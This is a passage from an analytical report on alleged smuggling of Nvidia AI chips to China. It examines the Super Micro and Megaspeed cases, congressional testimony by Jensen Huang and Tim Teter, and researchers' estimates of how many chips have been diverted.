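One failed order also cannot show how often such checks succeed. Most refused orders probably never lead to a criminal case, because the seller declines and the buyer goes elsewhere. The prosecutions therefore make sellers' checks look less effective than a full list of orders would.

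Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. They are charged with conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. As of May, the government had until June to decide whether to bring formal charges.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people who had worked for or with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and headed business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

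The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer," but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

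On paper, Company-1 was the end user. Prosecutors have not named its country. If such a buyer needed no licence there, BIS had no application to examine, and the main check before shipment was Super Micro's own approval of the order.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often treat that whole sum as the value of the diverted goods. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), for example, says prosecutors charged the three with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology.

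Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of everything Company-1 bought. They also allege that Company-1's servers had already gone to China by the time inspectors came to see them, which suggests a larger total, but they give no figure for it.

### The holds and the two inspections

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege*. They put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of controlling what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data-centre space.

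The leases suggest that somebody had rightly asked where Company-1 could put so many servers. A lease that Company-1 supplied could not prove the answer, so the compliance team needed evidence from somebody with no stake in the sale, such as the landlord or the electricity company.

The team went to inspect the servers in August 2025, three months after the alleged burst of shipments to China. It counted 2,107, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas and that the real servers were gone.

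The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December. On 18 December, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing replicas and moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

If the allegations are true, the company's audit was the clearer failure of the two visits, because its auditors counted replicas as servers. The Department of Justice says only that the defendants attempted to pass the government's inspection, and prosecutors had an indictment three months later. Inspectors who count boxes or read serial numbers can establish only that labels are present. Having someone switch on the servers and run a program would have been much more likely to expose replicas that did not work.

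### Sun's plea and Liaw's denial

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters report. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) gives 9 October as the date of the court filing that revealed the plea. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement 12 November, which may refer to a later document.

He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The first three counts match the charges that all three men faced in March, while the obstruction count was new. Under the agreement, he must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

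By pleading guilty, Sun admitted taking part in a conspiracy to send servers to China, which had previously only been alleged. His plea does not prove who directed him. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that he still denied the charges. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang is living in Taiwan and still regard him as a fugitive.

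If Sun testifies, he could explain what Liaw knew about Company-1's customers. Liaw's lawyers could point out that a cooperating witness usually hopes for a lighter sentence, so messages and payment records may matter as much as Sun's testimony. Prosecutors say the defendants coordinated through encrypted messaging apps.

### The Keelung indictment

In a separate Taiwanese case, the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. It alleges that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips.

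The allegation covers 57 per cent of the servers. Prosecutors do not claim that the whole batch reached China, which makes the figure more informative than the total value of an order. But EconoTimes does not say where the other 56 servers went, who the listed buyer was or which check failed. It also does not name the nine defendants' employers, so it is unclear from its account whether the alleged smugglers deceived the seller or had help from inside the company.

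The American cases also involve Taiwan. Super Micro's servers allegedly passed through the company's facilities there, and the Houston network falsely described some buyers as being in Taiwan or Thailand, according to O'Neill. Taiwanese investigators can visit warehouses and question freight forwarders that American agents would have to reach through Taiwan's government.

### Deceived sellers and accused insiders

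In their statements, the agents identified Hao Global's large supplier as the source of the chips but did not suggest that its staff knew of the scheme. The company that turned down the 750-server order was the target of the alleged deception. A closer look at the buyer could have made a difference in the first case and apparently did in the second.

The ALX and Earthmade cases are different because the accused ran the exporting businesses themselves. Giving such a company more compliance duties would achieve little if its owner intended to ignore them. Useful checks would have to come from its suppliers, bank, carriers or the government.

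In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse people on both the selling and buying sides. Charles Liang, the company's chief executive, responded to the allegations against a fellow co-founder and board member by saying that the company had itself been deceived. It cut ties with the three men, appointed an acting chief compliance officer and began an investigation under its independent directors. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had been in trouble over export-control rules before.

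The prosecutors' account partly supports Liang. The false end-user documents and the August replicas would have served little purpose if everyone at Super Micro had been part of the scheme. But Super Micro received the $2.5 billion for its servers, whatever Liaw and Chang stood to gain personally. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants aimed to drive sales and generate revenue.

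It is also hard to treat a company's co-founder as an outsider who tricked it. If the allegations are true, Super Micro staff noticed that Company-1's orders were growing too fast and had the authority to stop a shipment, but not to keep it stopped when the head of business development wanted it sent.

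## Megaspeed and what Nvidia checked

Super Micro dealt directly with the buyer that allegedly passed its servers on to China. Nvidia is usually a step further from the customer. Even so, it sent people to inspect the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, and later stopped selling to it.

The Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed. Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The evidence so far comes from company records, customs data, government statements and testimony to Congress, and no court has tested it.

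### From gaming company to Nvidia partner

Megaspeed used to be 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses company records to show a network of firms connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, uses Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership.

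In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the headquarters rule for Chinese companies that buy chips abroad. About three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive, transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated company in Singapore. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. This sequence comes from New York Times reporting, which McGuire (2026) summarises in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

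The transfer gave Megaspeed a parent in Singapore. It could have been an attempt to evade the new rule, or a real change of ownership by people who wanted to comply with it. The answer depends on who controlled the new parent, which investigators have not said. If a Chinese company controlled it, Megaspeed's chips needed a licence.

Four days is very little time to investigate a new owner. Nvidia may have begun vetting Megaspeed earlier, but then it would have needed to vet the company again when the ownership changed.

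### Alibaba's money

When it was certified, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, according to McGuire. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. The chips it later imported cost about $34,000 each on average, so its cash would have bought roughly 170.

Megaspeed then secured Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. Companies shipped to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

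Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of 110 contracts for Nvidia hardware, approved in 2024 and 2025 and worth $13.3 billion, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026). The records also include $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit and an $804 million order involving a supplier linked to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026). The order was for GB300s, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

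The $13.3 billion in contracts may exceed the value of the chips delivered, because a buyer can cancel a contract and the same hardware can be counted twice if one subsidiary buys it and sells it to another. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

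Alibaba's role was not in itself illegal, since it could then lawfully rent chips outside China, as Thairath Online noted. A small cloud company might also reasonably ask a huge customer to pay in advance. But a customer that provides billions can gain considerable control over a company that started with $5.7 million, and BIS had not said when such control would make the customer its parent company.

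### 136,000 chips and a gap

Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That was about 136,000 chips, according to Thairath Online, and more than half were Blackwells.

Crypto News Navigator, summarising Bloomberg's article, reported that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. It attributed the figure to inventory information shared with US officials. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, wrote that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips in Malaysia.

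The simplest innocent explanation is that the hardware was in storage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. An Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, according to MEXC, which carried the same summary of Bloomberg's article.

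Storage could easily explain a batch that arrived in November 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for most of the Blackwells, which had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its findings. A lack of electricity or cooling can delay installation that long, but 60,000 uninstalled chips would tie up about $2 billion at the average import price.

Some of the gap may come from how the chips were counted. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, it could appear as an import in both countries. Customs forms may list chips, boards or whole servers, so converting them to a chip count takes some guesswork. Nvidia's visits took place on particular days, while the import total covers more than two years. Megaspeed could also have lawfully moved some chips to a third country. But the customs data covered only two countries, so true imports could be higher.

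To settle the matter, someone would have to match the serial numbers of the imported chips with those in working machines and trace any that were missing. In the transcript published by Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, but that some were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. If those reports are right, storage cannot explain those chips. However, Warren was relying on press reports and did not say how many chips were involved.

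### The boxes Nvidia did not see

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. These dates come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

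Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because Nvidia's staff, who had been checking shipments at Megaspeed's sites, came to think the company was reluctant to show them every box, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the list.

On this account, Nvidia did more than collect documents and acted when the customer obstructed a check. But the listing came at most a few weeks after the government asked for Nvidia's records, so the boxes may not have been the only reason for it. It also came well over a year after Nvidia certified Megaspeed.

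Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, appears to have given a later date. He told House investigators that he directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary. Perhaps Nvidia stopped its own sales in June and widened the block in October. If Nvidia didn't actually block sales until October, Megaspeed had four more months to buy after Nvidia became suspicious.

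The committee also reported that in 2025 Teter might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwells as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would be less than 0.1 per cent of Megaspeed's Blackwells, and a clerical error could account for that many. However, the reason for the failure matters more than the number, because a customer's refusal to open boxes containing 50 chips is more worrying than the omission of 50 chips from a spreadsheet.

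### Supply through other sellers

According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. He thinks one of those customers may have been Aivres, an American server maker that is partly owned by Inspur and had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. The batch that arrived in November 2025 fits his account, although the order could date from before June.

Teter told the House committee that Nvidia had blocked sales to companies in Alice Huang's network since November, but might not have told the server makers. If it did not, the block could stop Nvidia's own sales but not those of the server makers, which normally supply data centres in South-East Asia. Nvidia may have worried about revealing a criminal investigation, but it could still have told server makers to get its approval for any order from Megaspeed, without explaining why.

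The Commerce Department could have warned every seller at once by blacklisting Megaspeed. It did not do so until November 2026, when it also blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary, according to trend.at's *Sanktionen gegen Megaspeed und Alibaba-Tochter* (2026). That was about 17 months after its agents inspected Megaspeed, and Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain the delay.

### What Nvidia could have seen before the first sale

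A red flag is a fact about a buyer or an order that suggests diversion and obliges the seller to ask more questions. The facts below existed when Megaspeed began buying chips on a large scale, or would have come out if Nvidia had asked about Megaspeed's owners, accounts and customers.

| Fact | How Nvidia could have learned it | Red flag? |
|---|---|---|
| New Singapore parent three weeks after the rule | Ask who owned Megaspeed and since when | Yes: the change affected whether it needed a licence |
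| Earlier life as a Chinese gaming company | Check its former name | Yes: its real headquarters might still be in China |
| Past Chinese state investment | Trace a chain of companies | Yes, but harder to find |
| No customers or experience | Ask for references | Weak alone, since every new firm starts this way |
| $5.7 million in cash | Ask for the 2023 accounts | Yes, once it wanted to spend far more |
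| Alibaba as main customer | Ask who would use the chips | Not alone, since renting was lawful |

Alibaba's commitment could explain how such a small company would pay for its chips, but it also gave Nvidia reason to ask what control Alibaba was getting in return. A seller that reviewed finances and ownership separately could have missed that the commitment might come with control.

Such a list is easier to assemble after journalists have spent months investigating one company. Nvidia may have asked these questions and received convincing answers. Jensen Huang told House investigators that he did not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, and that he had thought the company had "good operations", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

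### What came out later

The facts in the next table could not have influenced Nvidia's first sale, but some should have influenced later sales by Nvidia or the server makers.

| Fact | When it emerged | Red flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's request for sales records | May 2025, to Nvidia | Yes: investigators already suspected the buyer |
| Reluctance to open boxes | By June 2025, to Nvidia | Yes, and the strongest: the buyer was obstructing a check |
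| No activity at Megaspeed's Singapore office | October 2025, to reporters | Weak: a cloud company's machines are elsewhere |
| Gap between imported and observed chips | December 2025, in the press | Yes, until someone accounts for the chips |
| $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba unit | December 2026, in the press | Not alone, but a reason to examine who controlled Megaspeed |
| Chips reportedly in Shanghai | Cited in the Senate, December 2026 | More than a red flag if true: it would be diversion unless licensed |

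Nvidia learned of the first two before the public did. A server maker that received an order from Megaspeed in the summer of 2025 may not have known about either unless Nvidia or the government told it. By the end of the year, any seller could have found reason for caution in press reports.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law. Nvidia said it had looked into the company and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

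### From "no evidence" to the Senate

In 2025 Jensen Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reported that he had once been certain that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, so from then on there was clearly evidence of diversion, regardless of what had happened at Megaspeed.

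House investigators questioned Huang under oath on 1 December 2026. He had lost his post as chief executive in November and then got it back. He now said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but according to the committee, he would not say whether he stood by his earlier statement. He also did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. The committee published the transcript three days later and counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

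Huang went further in public at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia's customers sell to their own customers, and maintained that Nvidia had complied with all US export controls and had never knowingly diverted its chips.

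Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling involving Megaspeed but was investigating the possibility. Warren accused him of lying about diversion. He replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

That answer covers only one company, while Huang's 2025 statement covered all AI chip diversion. According to McGuire, Huang also told senators that he probably became aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smuggling. His earlier statement could have been honest if he made it before he learned this.

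Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. This is a narrower claim than saying Nvidia's checks worked, because it could be true even if Nvidia had asked Megaspeed very little. It also does not cover chips that reached Megaspeed through server makers. McGuire thinks the hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia at the very least, though he leaves it to investigators to decide what the company knew.

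Huang told the senators that Nvidia had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security, and had developed software to help locate its chips. The new posts may help with future customers if the people in them can stop a sale, but they are not evidence of what Nvidia checked in 2023.

### The general counsel's account

In his House interview, Huang repeatedly said Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer due diligence. Teter testified for nine hours the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter "absolutely" contradicted Huang (Paoletto, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the two accounts conflicted at times (quoted in Political Wire, *Nvidia Lawyer Contradicts Jensen Huang*, 2026).

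Huang and Teter appear to disagree about when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang accepted the date of June 2025 when a senator asked him, whereas Teter reportedly said October. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter also believes that Huang withheld information from him. Huang had presented Teter as the person in charge of checking customers. If Teter is right, Nvidia's chief compliance decision-maker lacked facts that its chief executive had.

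According to the committee's account of Teter's testimony, Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer in 2025 to discuss a Singaporean investigation. Teter said he understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was happening. He spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to enforcement officials. He said they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about a continuing investigation.

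Teter also described talks about licensed H200 sales, in which Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as intermediaries. When investigators mentioned reports that these firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters under US law because the licence covers only the recipients it names.

These accounts of closed interviews come largely from the committee's Republican majority, which selected the passages and wants Congress to pass export-control bills before the end of the year. Readers can check its claims about Huang against the transcript it published of his interview. Nvidia said Teter had answered questions about its compliance programme and described steps to strengthen its safeguards.

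### The investigation

The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments say instead that the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the inspection in June 2025. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

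Teter's approach and the handover may have come close together, so both accounts of the order of events could be accurate. That timing would not prove that one caused the other. House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 November what influence Nvidia had had, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

Megaspeed said on 12 November that it was conducting its own inquiry and welcomed appropriate scrutiny, according to *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Singapore's police have also confirmed that they are investigating suspected breaches of Singaporean law, MEXC reported, citing CNBC.

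Investigators may struggle to establish what Nvidia's leaders knew. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says Huang testified that he routinely deletes his messages. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents and correspondence on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

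## How many chips have reached China

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. Smugglers hide their shipments, and in 2025 sellers did not have to tell BIS each time a chip changed hands abroad. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, urged BIS to require such notices. Figures from inside China are also poor. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and much of the infrastructure is opaque. The totals that appear in the press are researchers' estimates based on criminal cases, reporting on Chinese resellers and customs data.

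Criminal cases and investigations cover chips as they leave lawful channels. They often include the model, price and date, but they omit undetected schemes. They can also overstate the total, because a front company may order more chips than it sends to China.

Selling these chips is legal inside China, and dealers there advertise them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from July 2024 that found more than 70 distributors, and a New York Times report from August 2024 that found nearly 100 shops. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can exaggerate their stock or advertise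 the same servers as other dealers.

Customs data give the declared value of goods by broad product category. They can reveal a scheme that no investigator has heard of, provided someone declared the goods honestly at one of the borders. But they rarely show which chip is inside a server.

Other evidence shows that chips are present or in use, but not how many there are. C4ADS reviewed six months of Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, counting only chips that a document named. Researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces cannot show how many chips a developer used, and they cannot by themselves show that the chips were in China, since the developer could have rented them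 in Malaysia.

### The known cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed. It covers chips and servers that physically entered China by the end of 2025, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It starts from a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
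| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming (Singapore) | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Three brokers in press reports | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor and two small sellers | 466 | 147 |
| Total, as Epoch AI rounds it | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up 89 per cent of the H100-equivalents, partly because many of their chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 that its total processing performance implies.

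The two large figures, for Super Micro and Megaspeed, are unproven. The Super Micro figure covers all $2.5 billion of servers that the front company bought. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 or more chips it imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued. Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If all of them are accounted for, the total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

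The number for Hao Global is much firmer, because it comes from a plea agreement. It is 0.6 per cent of the total.

### Doubtful claims and undetected cases

Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers went to China. Prosecutors tied only $510 million of that to specific weeks, but the indictment also says that "most of the servers" the front company ordered went there. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI's range is zero to 50,000 chips. It then reduces the figures for all the cases on the list together, assuming that about 80 per cent of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate.

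Epoch AI then adjusts for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that known cases make up about a quarter of the real volume, so it divides the known volume by about 0.25.

In round numbers, taking the middle of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed reduces the list's total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Eighty per cent of that is about 150,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives 600,000. Epoch AI instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The median result is about 530,000, and 90 per cent of the results fall between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

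This result depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI drew on research into tax evasion, where about 25 per cent of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent are. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable for repeat offenders, but a company that bought 300 servers through a shell company and then closed it may never be detected.

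The report also gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The central values agree, so the median should be about the same either way, but the low end of the estimate depends on which range the simulation used.

As an illustration (not an Epoch AI result), suppose the known cases contain 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total is 187,500. If they detect 60 per cent, it is 250,000. If they detect 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million, eight times the total at 80 per cent.

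### Counting resellers

Epoch AI made a second estimate, based on sales of smuggled chips inside China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful channel and then reach a buyer, so this estimate should be close to the estimate of diversion.

The calculation multiplies the number of resellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 resellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 resellers and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips a year. This method produces a wide range because both inputs are uncertain. The two low ends multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips and the two high ends to 1.8 million, though both extremes are unlikely.

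The result also depends on how closely resellers' sales are correlated. Epoch AI assumed a shared market-wide swing plus separate variation for each reseller. Treating each reseller's sales as independent would make the total look more certain than it is, because high and low sales would largely cancel out. Assuming that all resellers sold the same amount would spread any error in that amount across the whole market.

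For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimated range for the number of resellers to between 20 and 200, because journalists had published fewer counts. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20. Nvidia's B200 was the most sought-after chip and the most widely available. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the total, so Epoch AI raised its upper limit on a reseller's sales for those months. It converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

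Adding the $1 billion to the list of diversion cases could count the same servers twice. Super Micro's servers allegedly went to China during the same three months, and the Financial Times often mentioned Super Micro's products. Epoch AI could not tell how much the $1 billion overlaps with the Super Micro case.

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a reseller. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through the market that journalists can see, and scaled up its result to cover the rest. The median estimate for resale is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

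### The combined figure

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from both, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because its cases include specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median number of actual chips is about 466,000.

Counterintuitively, the answer is closer to the resale figure when diversion has more weight, because averaging pushes the median up. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and when the simulation averages a very high draw with an ordinary one, the result is still high.

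Averaging also narrows the range without adding new evidence. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either estimate alone. This is justified only to the extent that the two estimates have different sources of error. They partly do, but both include the three brokers in the table and rely on some of the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI says it is almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. Its diversion estimate alone does not support that much confidence, since it leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the total is below 180,000.

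Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smuggled computing power tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The estimated number of chips rose by only two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase came from the switch to more powerful Blackwell chips.

### Estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some to China.

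ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI dates this estimate to April 2025, which must be a slip, because the article discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026.)

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
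| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The medians for the whole period are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied partly on CNAS's work. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure of 140,000 for 2024 and added 312,000 for 2025 from a simulation modelled on CNAS's. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses CNAS's ranges for the number of resellers in 2024 and for their sales. If those ranges are too high, Epoch AI's figure is too high as well.

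The estimates also draw on the same Super Micro case. It supplies half of Epoch AI's list of allegations, and ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the charges. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both used the Financial Times report as well. The brokers' orders on Epoch AI's list, for $120 million and $103 million, are among the cases CNAS cited a year earlier.

ChinaTalk also treated each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as equal to an H100. CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older and weaker, so Epoch AI converts the 140,000 to 103,000 H100-equivalents. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 415,000.

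### Servers from Malaysia

Customs data come closer to an independent check. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear in official statistics as both a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

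Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because smugglers have good reason to give Malaysian officials a false description or destination but much less reason to mislead customs officers in China, where selling the chips is legal. If the whole $3.2 billion were AI servers at the Super Micro case's average price of about $31,000 per chip, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips.

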